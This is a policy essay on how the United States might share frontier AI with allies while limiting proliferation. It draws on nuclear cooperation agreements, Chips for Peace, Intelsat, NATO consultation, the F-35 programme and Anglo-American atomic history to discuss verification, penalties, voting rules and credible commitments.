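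Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) studied a narrower group of transfers: bomb designs, large amounts of weapons-grade material, and help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. Countries that received this sensitive help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. If the danger comes mostly from these items, a supplier can withhold them and still sell reactors. Kroenig was one of four critics who responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

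In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that since 1972 countries receiving IAEA technical aid related to nuclear fuel had been more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The agency's aid may therefore have made some of the misuse it checks for easier.

The recipients of nuclear aid in these studies were not chosen at random, so they may have differed from other countries to begin with. In a separate study of more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, Fuhrmann found that suppliers used nuclear aid to strengthen their alliances and to court the enemies of their enemies. A country with dangerous enemies also has more reason to want a bomb. Researchers can adjust for known conflicts but not for every threat a government perceives.

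Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a country technically more able to build weapons, but argues that it also creates political obstacles to building them. Outsiders are more likely to detect a secret weapons programme, and a country that relies on foreign fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions. About 30 countries run nuclear power plants today, but only nine have nuclear weapons. Two of these, Israel and North Korea, have never had a commercial nuclear power plant.

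These findings are more consistent than they first appear. India's uninspected research reactor gave it material and experience, but didn't make it depend much on the suppliers' later goodwill. A power plant that needs foreign fuel for 40 years keeps the supplier involved. Hosted access to an AI model is more like the power plant, and an irrevocable copy of the model's weights is more like India's reactor.

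### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adapts the nuclear bargain to AI. Members would make three commitments:

- **Safety regulation.** Each member would require frontier models developed or used on its territory to meet common safety standards. The rules would cover only models with capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, and governments would monitor the largest users of cloud computing to find the developers.
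- **Benefit sharing.** The countries that gain most from AI would help the others, especially poorer ones. Recipients could choose among cheaper access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing power to run them, training and cash.
- **Non-proliferation.** Members would work together to keep high-risk AI away from non-members. They would protect model weights from theft and coordinate their export controls on chips, and perhaps on cloud computing and dangerous models too.

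Benefit sharing is meant to compensate members for what they lose by keeping the other two commitments. If months of safety tests drove some developers abroad, for example, cheaper access to the best models would offset part of the loss. Export controls would give developers less reason to leave, because they would struggle to get enough chips outside the group. The group could also expel a member that broke the rules, cutting off its access to frontier hardware and software.

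O'Keefe proposes that members write common standards into their own laws rather than answer to a world regulator, which governments would be unlikely to accept. An international body could inspect members, and members could also review one another, as governments already do on money laundering. Powerful members would also use their intelligence services to check compliance.

A member that could keep the shared chips or weights after leaving would have less to fear from expulsion, so hosted access suits the plan best. The threat of expulsion also depends on how much a country would lose outside the group. O'Keefe warns that the plan would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and stayed out. The plan is already somewhat weaker than it was in 2024, because an expelled country could fall back on downloadable Chinese models. It also depends on governments regulating their own AI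 industries in good faith, which is harder if they see those industries as vital to national security.

The heads of leading AI companies made a related proposal at a private lunch during the June 2026 G7 summit in Évian, France. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the United States to lead a coalition that would shape international AI rules. Amodei suggested that members cooperate on structured access to frontier models, chip trade that excluded China, and the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum to set testing standards and assess risks. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) attributes the call for a coalition to all three. Most of what outsiders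 know about the lunch comes from anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead, but the governments made no binding commitments. The timing was awkward because the American export order against Anthropic was five days old. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that the French president was using the summit to explore access through "trusted partners".

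The reported proposals resemble parts of *Chips for Peace*, but they leave out its obligation to help poorer countries. The companies also have commercial reasons to want a coalition, since structured access would bring them customers and agreed rules might make another sudden export order less likely.

### Where AI differs from uranium

Nuclear inspectors can check for missing uranium and plutonium by weighing what a plant has. If it should have 100 kilograms of plutonium and has only 92, the missing eight kilograms are about enough for a bomb. A similar check would not reveal the theft of an AI model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. American nuclear agreements also include the right to demand material back, but this right would be almost useless for weights because an ally could return the disk and keep a copy.

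It is also much harder to measure how dangerous an AI model is than how enriched uranium is. The Saudi nuclear agreement would limit any enrichment with American technology to 5%, or to 20% after a further study, and inspectors can test a sample against those limits. Instead of measuring danger directly, proposals for AI treaties often use the number of calculations in a model's training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, so the highest is 10,000 times the lowest.

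Better training methods can make any fixed computing threshold obsolete. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years. Regulators could then miss an equally dangerous model unless they had lowered the threshold. Safety tests help, but the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, said that they can't certify a system as safe.

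Even a well-tested model can help both an engineer protecting a power grid and a criminal attacking it, since they might ask it the same question. O'Keefe notes that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so an ally that accepted a ban on all sensitive AI activity would give up far more than the UAE did by accepting such a ban in nuclear energy.

Private companies own the leading models and hold the records that would show misuse. The American government can permit an export, but it can't keep a promise of access unless a company supplies the model. The nuclear industry has a milder version of this problem. The Arms Control Association points out that no American company has sold a reactor to India since the 2008 agreement.

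Chips are the part of AI most like uranium, because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. Hosted access is in one respect easier to police than a reactor, because the provider can monitor its use continuously. An AI agreement could therefore rely mostly on chips and hosted access.

### Terms for an AI agreement

The agreement could list the ministries, companies and laboratories that may use a model, along with forbidden uses. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes, and called the test a "peaceful" explosion. That is a reason to define forbidden uses in advance. If a cybersecurity agency may use the model for defence, for example, the agreement should state whether the agency may also practise attacks on its own networks.

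If the provider hosted the model, it would check its own records for signs of a breach. For example, one account might be active from several countries at once, or send the huge, systematic sets of questions that a company would need to train a copy of the model. These patterns would justify an inquiry but wouldn't prove a breach, since a large hospital network could also produce some of them. If the ally ran the model on its own computers, it would have to keep records that were hard to alter and let inspectors examine them.

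**Security audits.** Independent experts could try to break into a data centre, review its network and check who can enter it. They might find breaches of the security rules, such as a former employee's account that still works or a break-in attempt that nobody noticed. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which an international network of safety institutes would audit models, information security and company governance, and could pause development.

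Audits are better at finding weak security than at finding theft. Network records may show an unusually large transfer, but a careful thief could send the model's weights out slowly or delete the records. Sometimes the first sign of theft would be a copy of the model running somewhere else.

An ally may also fear that foreign auditors will learn its secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests that even rivals could work together on verification methods. It describes the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft and its sensors first, or supply its own aircraft. An ally could similarly inspect the auditors' software before they used it, or run the software on its own computers.

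**Chip location checks.** Inspectors don't have to count every chip. If a share *m* of the chips is missing and they ask to see *n* chips chosen at random from a long list of serial numbers, the chance that they find at least one missing is approximately:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Suppose an ally has 100,000 chips and someone has sold 1,000 of them. Inspectors who checked 300 serial numbers at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one chip missing. If only 100 had been sold, the chance would be about 26%. Inspectors would need to choose the serial numbers themselves and arrive soon afterwards, before anyone could bring in chips from another site.

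Remote checks of a chip's location could cover the time between visits. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal has to travel both ways, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the reply takes. If a server in Abu Dhabi received a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 600 kilometres of it. A chip in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, about 6,000 kilometres away, would need at least 40 milliseconds to reply.

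A late or missing answer could mean smuggling, a slow network or a broken chip, so it would be a reason to send an inspector. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another machine near the server. O'Keefe cautions that nobody yet knows how well such hardware checks would withstand a well-funded attacker.

These checks apply only to registered chips, so they can't show that an ally has no secret data centre using chips from another source. The Additional Protocol tries to solve the same problem in nuclear inspection by giving inspectors a right to visit undeclared sites, and an AI agreement could do the same. Electricity use and satellite images would help inspectors find large data centres, though not small ones.

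**Limits on resale.** An ally could agree not to sell chips or pass on model access without the leading state's consent. Location checks would reveal many chip sales, as would registered serial numbers turning up on the second-hand market. Renting is harder to detect because the chips don't move. A data centre in Malaysia could pass every location check while a Chinese company used it over the internet. Inspectors would need records of its customers and who paid the bills, and a front company could still deceive them.

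American nuclear agreements also control plutonium produced in American reactors. The closest AI equivalent would be an American right to approve the release of any model trained on American chips. An ally might accept this for models with dangerous capabilities, but a rule covering every model would make the ally's whole AI industry depend on American permission.

**Graded penalties.** American law requires the United States to end nuclear exports to a country for certain serious breaches, though the president can waive the penalty. Cold War presidents used a similar power to keep sending aid to allies that had broken the trade embargo. A penalty deters a breach only if:

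q × r × L > G

Here *q* is the chance that someone detects the breach, *r* is the chance that the leading state then imposes the penalty, *L* is what the ally would lose from the penalty, and *G* is what the ally would gain from the breach.

Suppose an ally could gain $200 million by allowing a forbidden resale, with a 25% chance of detection. Losing all its AI access would cost it $8 billion, but it thinks the leading state would have only a 5% chance of cutting it off if the sale were detected. The expected penalty is 0.25 × 0.05 × $8 billion, or $100 million, which is less than the gain from the sale. A temporary suspension would cost the ally only $1 billion, but with a 90% chance of being imposed after detection, its expected cost is $225 million. The smaller penalty is the better deterrent in this example because the ally thinks it is much more likely to be imposed.

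The agreement could set out the penalties in advance, perhaps like this:

| Breach | First response | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Late or incomplete records | Warning and 30 days to correct them | Lower limit on model use |
| Failed security audit | No new chips until the site passes | Removal of the newest models from that site |
| Missing chips | Immediate inspection and a pause in deliveries | Smaller deliveries and a ban on the company responsible |
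| Deliberate transfer to a rival | Suspension of everyone involved | End of the agreement |

Where possible, the penalty should fall on whoever broke the rules. Cutting off a country's hospitals from advanced AI because one data-centre company rented chips to the wrong customer would punish people who could not have prevented it, and would give other allies a reason to avoid the agreement. The ally should also know what it must do to regain access. If it would lose all access whether or not it admitted a breach, it would have little reason to report missing chips, and inspectors would lose one of their best sources of information.

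## Sharing ownership and decisions

An ally that agrees to give up its own advanced AI programme can't easily change its mind. Its engineers would find jobs elsewhere and its chips would become obsolete, so it would have to restart from far behind. The leading state could take advantage of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ally's programme would earn it $4 billion a year, and it closes the programme in return for access to American models worth $6 billion a year. Three years later, its best alternative to the deal might be worth only $1 billion a year. The United States could then raise its prices until the access was worth little more than $1 billion a year to the ally, which would still have to accept.

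A supply contract also lets the supplier decide which models to build and when to stop. A share in the project would give the ally part of the profits, and a vote might let it resist worse terms. A veto would be a form of power sharing, so a leading state would be reluctant to grant one. But the United States has given allies votes over a strategic technology before, with communications satellites.

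### Intelsat

In 1962 Congress authorised a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build a worldwide satellite network with other countries. The United States had the technology and money to go ahead alone. According to its own company history (Comsat, 1978), Comsat had ordered its first satellite and raised about $196 million from investors before any international agreement existed.

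American officials wanted partners for political reasons, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. They hoped for a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in poorer countries, and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network only for rich ones. They also needed other governments to agree on radio frequencies and ground stations. NASA notes that Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Japan already had stations when the first satellite went up.

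In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries created the organisation that became Intelsat. Each member's expected telephone traffic determined its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States, represented by Comsat, 61%, though Forethought gives 60.1%. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Canada, Australia and Japan 8.5% between them. Of the estimated $200 million cost, Britain's share was $16.8 million and the American share was $122 million.

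Comsat managed the system. If members couldn't agree unanimously, a simple majority of votes settled ordinary matters, so the United States could win those by itself. Fourteen important matters, such as the type of satellite and the budget, needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5 points, so the United States needed some European support. But after 60 days without agreement on certain satellites, budgets, contracts or launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. Europe could therefore only delay the first satellites if the other three countries sided with the United States.

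The allies together had only 39%, so they could never outvote the United States. The treaty also limited countries that joined later to a combined 17%, taken proportionally from the original members' shares. The American share could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6% (61% × 0.83).

In exchange for their money, members got satellite service, a return on their investment and free use of inventions from Intelsat's contracts, except those related to rockets. If bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, Comsat was supposed to spread the contracts in proportion to members' shares. But few European companies could compete with American ones. By the early 1970s the United States had supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital but received 92% of its spending.

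Members that wanted their own satellites still needed American rockets. A White House directive, *NSAM 338* (1965), supported a single global system and let officials refuse to share space technology. American officials later said in a US State Department document that the backers of a regional system would have to persuade two-thirds of Intelsat's members that it would do the organisation no significant economic harm. They acknowledged that this narrowed an earlier American offer to launch European satellites. Having a vote in Intelsat thus gave European governments no control over American launchers, and in 1973 they decided to build their own.

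### The settlement of the 1970s

The United States had obtained its favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them. Both sides expected Europe to bargain from a stronger position once its technology improved. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreement opened for signature in August 1971 (Intelsat, 1971) and took effect in February 1973.

Comsat lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979. Votes on the board were still based on use of the satellites, but no member could cast more than 40%, and the board divided any excess equally among the other governors. A major decision now needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they held. The United States could still block the first route alone while it had 40% of the votes, but to block the second as well, it needed three other governors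 to side with it. Every member state also had one vote in a new assembly that considered general policy.

As other countries used the satellites more, the American share continued to fall. It was 23% in the mid-1980s, according to the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*, and 19% in 1996, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. This was still the largest share of any member.

American influence over Intelsat fell less than the American share of the vote. In 1999 the US Senate considered a bill to withhold direct access to the American market until Intelsat became a private company. Congress passed a version of it in 2000, and Intelsat privatised the following year. Competition from fibre-optic cables also pushed Intelsat towards privatisation, so the law was not the only cause. But it gave the United States, which held about a fifth of the shares, a way to put pressure on the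 whole organisation without winning a vote.

The United States gained a great deal in the early years, when it had most of the control. It persuaded Intelsat to use high-orbit satellites that stay above one point on the Earth. AT&T's lower-orbit system would have needed more satellites and much more expensive ground stations, which poorer countries could not easily afford. Intelsat's first satellite went into service in 1965, and the network reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet Union didn't launch a rival system until 1971, and that system stayed small.

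The allies also gained, since they could not have built a comparable system in the 1960s. Comsat reported that the price of a call from New York to London fell from $12 to $5 or less by 1978.

### What Intelsat suggests for AI

Forethought proposes Intelsat as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Other writers have looked to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, or CERN. Forethought considers Intelsat a useful addition to these models because AGI, like satellite communications, would have mostly commercial uses but great strategic importance.

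Intelsat also shows that governments can move fast. The first agreement came only two years after the American law, partly because the United States negotiated with a small group and left the hardest questions for later. Weighted votes kept the United States in charge while giving its allies some influence. Forethought takes no position on whether governments should build AGI together.

The comparison has weaknesses, several of which Forethought discusses. AGI would matter far more to armed forces than communications satellites did, and even Intelsat had trouble getting technical information from American military projects because of export rules. Forethought suggests limiting full access to a few close allies and giving other members less.

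The American government also controlled the rockets and paid for much of the early satellite research, while private companies own today's leading AI models and most of the chips. Congress could choose a single company to represent the country in 1962, but now it would have to persuade or force several competing companies to work together.

The United States needed little foreign technology for its satellites, but it needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories for its AI. Allies could therefore demand better terms than in 1964, although the negotiations would probably take longer.

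The promise to renegotiate may be the hardest part to copy. The United States agreed to a smaller future role because it expected its technological lead to shrink anyway. If AI speeds up AI research, the lead could grow instead. Washington would then have less reason to make such a promise and even less to keep it. Forethought leaves open whether any agreement could be enforced against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

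A more detailed proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, would give the United States 52% of the votes and ban members from training frontier models outside the project. The author thinks most of the gains would come from having a monopoly on AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A monopoly would make an ally's share more valuable because no competitor could overtake the project. But every American company near the frontier would have to join or stop training frontier models, which would be much harder to arrange than anything Intelsat required.

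### Consultation without a veto

American allies have had less formal power over nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Europeans could see that Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach American cities. Many doubted the United States would still risk nuclear war to defend Europe.

In the early 1960s the United States proposed a jointly owned fleet, the Multilateral Force. It would have had 25 surface ships with 200 Polaris missiles and a crew from several countries on each ship. Members would have shared the cost, but the United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles, so the plan did little to ease allies' doubts about American resolve. West Germany was interested, Britain was reluctant and France was hostile. President Johnson stopped pressing for the plan at the end of 1964.

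NATO instead created the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. Defence ministers use it to discuss nuclear strategy and agree on guidelines. All NATO members except France now belong. The United States had already said that it would consult allies before using nuclear weapons if there was time. The group gave allies more information and a regular chance to influence plans, but no vote that could bind an American president.

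Several allies, including Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, also host American nuclear bombs. American personnel guard the bombs, and nobody can use them unless the American president releases them. In a war, allied pilots would drop them from allied aircraft. A host government can refuse to fly the mission or ask the United States to take the bombs away. Similarly, an ally that hosted an American data centre could cut off the electricity, but it couldn't run the models without the company that owned them.

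Consultation seems to have been enough for West Germany, which signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and never built a bomb. But the Nuclear Planning Group was not the only reason, since West Germany also hosted many American troops and its neighbours would have strongly opposed a German bomb. Consultation was not enough for France, which tested its own bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. Britain joined the group but kept its own weapons.

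Even the allies that accepted the arrangement sometimes had unpleasant surprises. To end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey without asking the Turkish government. In 1978, long after the Nuclear Planning Group began work, President Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb, which West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had taken political risks at home to support. The following year, however, allies helped shape NATO's decision to put new missiles in Europe while offering the Soviet Union arms talks.

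Consultation may satisfy allies less on AI than it has on nuclear weapons. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so an ally without a veto has never had to accept a decision to use one. Companies and governments use AI models every day, so an ally with no say over prices, release dates or safety rules would notice its lack of power much more often.

### Payments and work in the F-35 programme

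The F-35 combat aircraft program gave allies an industrial stake. Eight countries joined the United States in developing the aircraft, at three levels based mainly on how much they paid. Britain contributed about $2 billion, Italy $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million. Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway each paid about $110 million to $175 million. According to Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a partner's level affected how much technology it received, its ability to bid for work and its place in the queue for aircraft.

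A partner's payment gave its companies the right to compete for contracts, but didn't guarantee them a fixed share of the work. Companies won contracts by offering the best value. British companies make about 15% of each aircraft by value. The arrangement rewarded partners as production grew, but it also made the United States depend on factories in their countries.

Britain contributed more than any other foreign partner but still had to negotiate for control over its aircraft. In 2006 it threatened to leave the programme unless the United States shared the technology needed to operate and maintain them independently. The two governments reached an agreement later that year.

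Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002 and planned to buy 100 aircraft, and its companies made more than 900 of the parts. In July 2019 it received the first parts of Russia's S-400 air-defence system. American officials feared that Russia could use the S-400 to learn how to detect the F-35, and within days the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the programme. Turkey said it had already paid $1.4 billion.

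Turkey's role in production made its removal slow and expensive but did not prevent it. The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on replacing Turkish suppliers, while Turkish companies stood to lose about $9 billion of future work. A similar stake in an AI project would give an ally some protection against being excluded casually, but much less in a serious security dispute, because the leading state would lose less than the ally and could accept that loss.

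### Proposals for joint AI projects

Belfield considers the F-35 programme the most relevant model for a joint AI project. Under the 2024 proposal, the United States, its allies and private companies would pay for very large data centres in the United States and train frontier models there. American agencies would run the data centres' security. The project would begin with a pilot, for which the governments would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips. If the first model succeeded, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for another. Later, the project could absorb the remaining private and national projects.

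Users in member countries could get hosted access to the model. Alternatively, a licensed organisation in each country could receive the model's weights under close monitoring and adapt the model to local needs.

Allies would help the United States cover costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would give it access to their chipmaking, energy and researchers. Belfield also expects a joint project to be safer. One leader would find it harder to make a reckless decision in secret if several governments had to see the evidence first, and rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise attack. The case for sharing costs is weaker if American companies can raise the money without government help.

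However, the United States would have to share access and benefits, and spies would have more people to recruit. Belfield ranks an allied project above a purely private or national one on five of seven criteria, including legitimacy and safety. It ranks second to a national project on security and last on feasibility.

Belfield doubts that the United States would accept binding votes. It would more likely consult the allies and then decide for itself, and an unhappy ally could leave. The threat to leave is credible from a country that supplies chip equipment, but weak from one that has closed its AI programme, put its money into data centres in America and has nothing else to withhold.

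In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that investors all over the world be able to buy shares in them. Governments would set rules for responsible development, improve how the companies are run and reduce the risk that a state would seize foreigners' shares. They could add international agreements where useful. Bostrom argues that this model is imperfect but more practical than copying Intelsat, CERN or the Manhattan Project, especially if AGI is only a few years away.

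Shares would give an ally some insurance. If its pension funds owned 2% of a company that paid out $100 billion a year, they would receive $2 billion a year, even if the company's models had taken business from the ally's own firms. The ally could buy the shares without waiting for a treaty and sell them if it lost confidence in the company.

It would gain little control, however. A 2% shareholder can't decide which models a company builds, and American regulators can block or restrict foreign investments that threaten national security. The company must also obey American law. The sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar invested in Anthropic in 2025, but the American export order of June 2026 still applied to citizens of both countries. Foreign shareholding therefore suits an ally that mainly fears losing income, since it does little to protect access.

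Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would distribute advanced AI and perhaps develop it. They compare it to Gavi, which helps poorer countries get vaccines, and to the IAEA's reserve of nuclear fuel. Its main purpose would be to help countries that the market serves badly, but they add that shared access might encourage states to accept common safety rules.

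The Collaborative could not safely distribute every useful model, and the countries that need these models most may lack the infrastructure and trained people to use them. It could supply models to an ally that never expected to build frontier AI, but a country asked to close a serious programme would probably want a more definite share of the ownership or the votes.

### Who can block a decision

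A member's influence depends on the voting rules as well as its share of the votes. The three cases below use invented numbers for a joint AI project in which each member's votes match its share of the costs and a decision needs 60% of the votes. The allies pay 45% of the costs in the first case and 55% in the second. In the third they again pay 45%, but the American vote is limited to 40% and the other members divide the excess equally, as in Intelsat.

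| | Allies pay 45% | Allies pay 55% | Allies pay 45%, American vote capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 55% | 45% | 40% |
| Japan | 15% | 18% | 18% |
| Germany | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| Britain | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| South Korea | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Netherlands | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Support the United States needs to pass a decision | Any one ally | Japan, or almost any two other allies | Almost any two allies |
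| Can the United States block alone? | Yes | Yes | No, it needs one ally |
| Smallest group of allies that can block without the United States | All five | Japan, Germany and Britain | Japan, Germany and either Britain or South Korea |

In the first case, Japan pays three times as much as the Netherlands but has no more power. Any one ally can give the United States the 5 points it needs, so the allies can block a decision only if they all oppose it.

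When the allies pay 55%, Japan, Germany and Britain can block a decision together. Japan becomes the most useful ally to the United States, because it is the only one that can single-handedly supply the 15 points the United States needs to pass a decision. Paying more gives the allies more influence over what passes, but the United States can still block any decision.

The cap takes away that American veto even though the allies pay no more than in the first case. If all five agree, they have exactly 60%. A two-thirds threshold would restore the veto, since the allies would be almost 7 points short. An ally should therefore negotiate the cap and the threshold together.

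An ally should also ask what happens if members can't agree. Suppose it keeps its access to the models until members vote to end it. The United States would then need one other ally's support to cut it off. If members instead had to renew the access every year, the United States could end it by voting no. Neither rule would help the ally if the American government could stop the access with an export order, without asking the project's members.

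## Making the promise believable

An ally that closes its AI programme can do little if the leading state then delivers less than it promised. The ally can foresee this, so it may refuse a deal that would have left both sides better off. The leading state then loses the ally's help because it can't show that it would keep its word.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses it to explain why two states sometimes fight a war that both would prefer to avoid. Nobody can enforce an agreement between them, and one of them will later have a reason to break it. This can lead to war even if neither state is greedy or misjudges the other. In 1939, for example, Stalin wanted Finland to give up some tiny islands that he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands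 to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

An ally considering an AI deal is not choosing between peace and war, but it also has to decide whether to make a concession that will weaken it in the next negotiation. Take again the invented ally that closes a programme worth $4 billion a year in return for access worth $6 billion a year. Over ten years the programme would earn it $40 billion, and the access would be worth $60 billion if the leading state kept its promise. If the leading state raised its prices after three years, so that the access was worth only $1 billion a year, the ally would get 3 × 6 + 7 × 1 = $25 billion. (These figures ignore interest.)

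| Chance that the leading state keeps its promise | Expected value of accepting | Value of refusing | Does the ally accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $53 billion | $40 billion | Yes |
| 60% | $46 billion | $40 billion | Yes |
| 40% | $39 billion | $40 billion | No |
| 20% | $32 billion | $40 billion | No |

The ally refuses the deal if it thinks the chance that the leading state will keep its promise is below about 43%. That chance depends partly on the terms of the deal, because the leading state could gain up to $5 billion a year for seven years, or $35 billion in total, by breaking its promise and raising prices. A deal that left less to gain from breaking it would be easier to believe.

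### How Britain lost American nuclear cooperation

Britain made a similar bargain over the atomic bomb. In 1941 its scientists were ahead of the Americans, and the government showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. Andrew Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* quotes Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, warning against putting Britain at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour. A year later Britain could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. By then the United States had the Manhattan Project and was reluctant to let British scientists join.

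In August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither the United States nor Britain would use the atomic bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). Scientists in the same field would exchange information fully. For the design and operation of large plants, however, the agreement offered only "ad hoc arrangements", and it let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. The promise was therefore weakest on plants, the area where Britain would later need the most help.

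In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, saying that full collaboration would continue after the war "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". According to Brown, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about it. After he died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated text, so the secretary of war asked the British for a photocopy. The State Department's history prints the reply as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

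President Truman signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada that November. The British then asked for help with reactors to make plutonium. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes the argument that followed. Prime Minister Clement Attlee wrote that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to information. Truman replied that he had meant only basic science. American negotiators also worried that they might have to publish a new agreement through the United Nations, and that plutonium plants in Britain would be vulnerable in a future war.

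In August 1946 the McMahon Act ended most of the exchange. It restricted civilian as well as military nuclear information, with penalties up to death for passing it on. Congress passed the law without knowing about the promise, since it did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained in June 1947 that Washington had not observed the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. The American ambassador replied that the law bound his government (Douglas, 1947, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*).

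Britain still had uranium. Under a temporary arrangement from July 1946, it split new ore equally with the United States. Britain had little use for its half yet, while the American programme was running short. In January 1948 they agreed that the United States would get most of the ore, and Britain gave up its right to consent to the use of the bomb. In return Britain received information in nine areas, though Arneson admits that the United States shared less than the British wanted. Once Britain had run down its stocks, which gave the United States the ore it needed, it had lost its best means of getting more information.

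By then Britain had secretly begun building its own bomb. Bevin told ministers in January 1947 that the country could not accept an American monopoly. Britain tested the bomb in October 1952.

### What restored the sharing

Congress changed the law on 2 July 1958, and the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. It let them exchange information about weapon design, and an amendment in 1959 added nuclear materials and parts. Historians have variously attributed the change to Britain's own success, Soviet advances, and close ties between the people involved. Earlier attempts to restore the exchange help test these explanations.

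| Period | British weapons | Soviet advance | Leaders | What Britain got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–50 | None yet | First atomic bomb | Attlee and Truman | Talks that led nowhere |
| 1952–54 | First atomic bomb | First thermonuclear test | Churchill and Eisenhower, wartime colleagues | Few practical benefits |
| 1957–58 | First hydrogen bomb | Sputnik | Macmillan and Eisenhower, also wartime colleagues | A broad exchange of nuclear technology |

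Friendship between leaders explains the least. Churchill knew Eisenhower as well as Harold Macmillan did but got little from him, partly because Eisenhower's adviser on atomic affairs was less willing to share. Ties at lower levels may have mattered more. Ball (2009), in *Military nuclear relations between the United States and Great Britain*, argues that relations between the two countries' armed forces, especially their air forces, are essential to understanding what their leaders did. The historian Baylis reports that many American scientists, officials and politicians thought the McMahon Act was a mistake and worked with the British to repeal it. British officials told him this in confidence, so it is hard to check.

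Soviet progress alone did not persuade the Americans either. The Soviet bomb of 1949 led Britain to ask for full collaboration. But in February 1950 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb and then in Britain's nuclear programme, was exposed as a Soviet spy, and the talks collapsed. Sputnik, in October 1957, was a greater shock because it suggested that the Soviet Union had better missiles. Within three weeks Macmillan was in Washington, and Eisenhower promised to seek closer cooperation. Britain's first fully successful hydrogen-bomb test came two weeks later, so it can't have prompted the promise.

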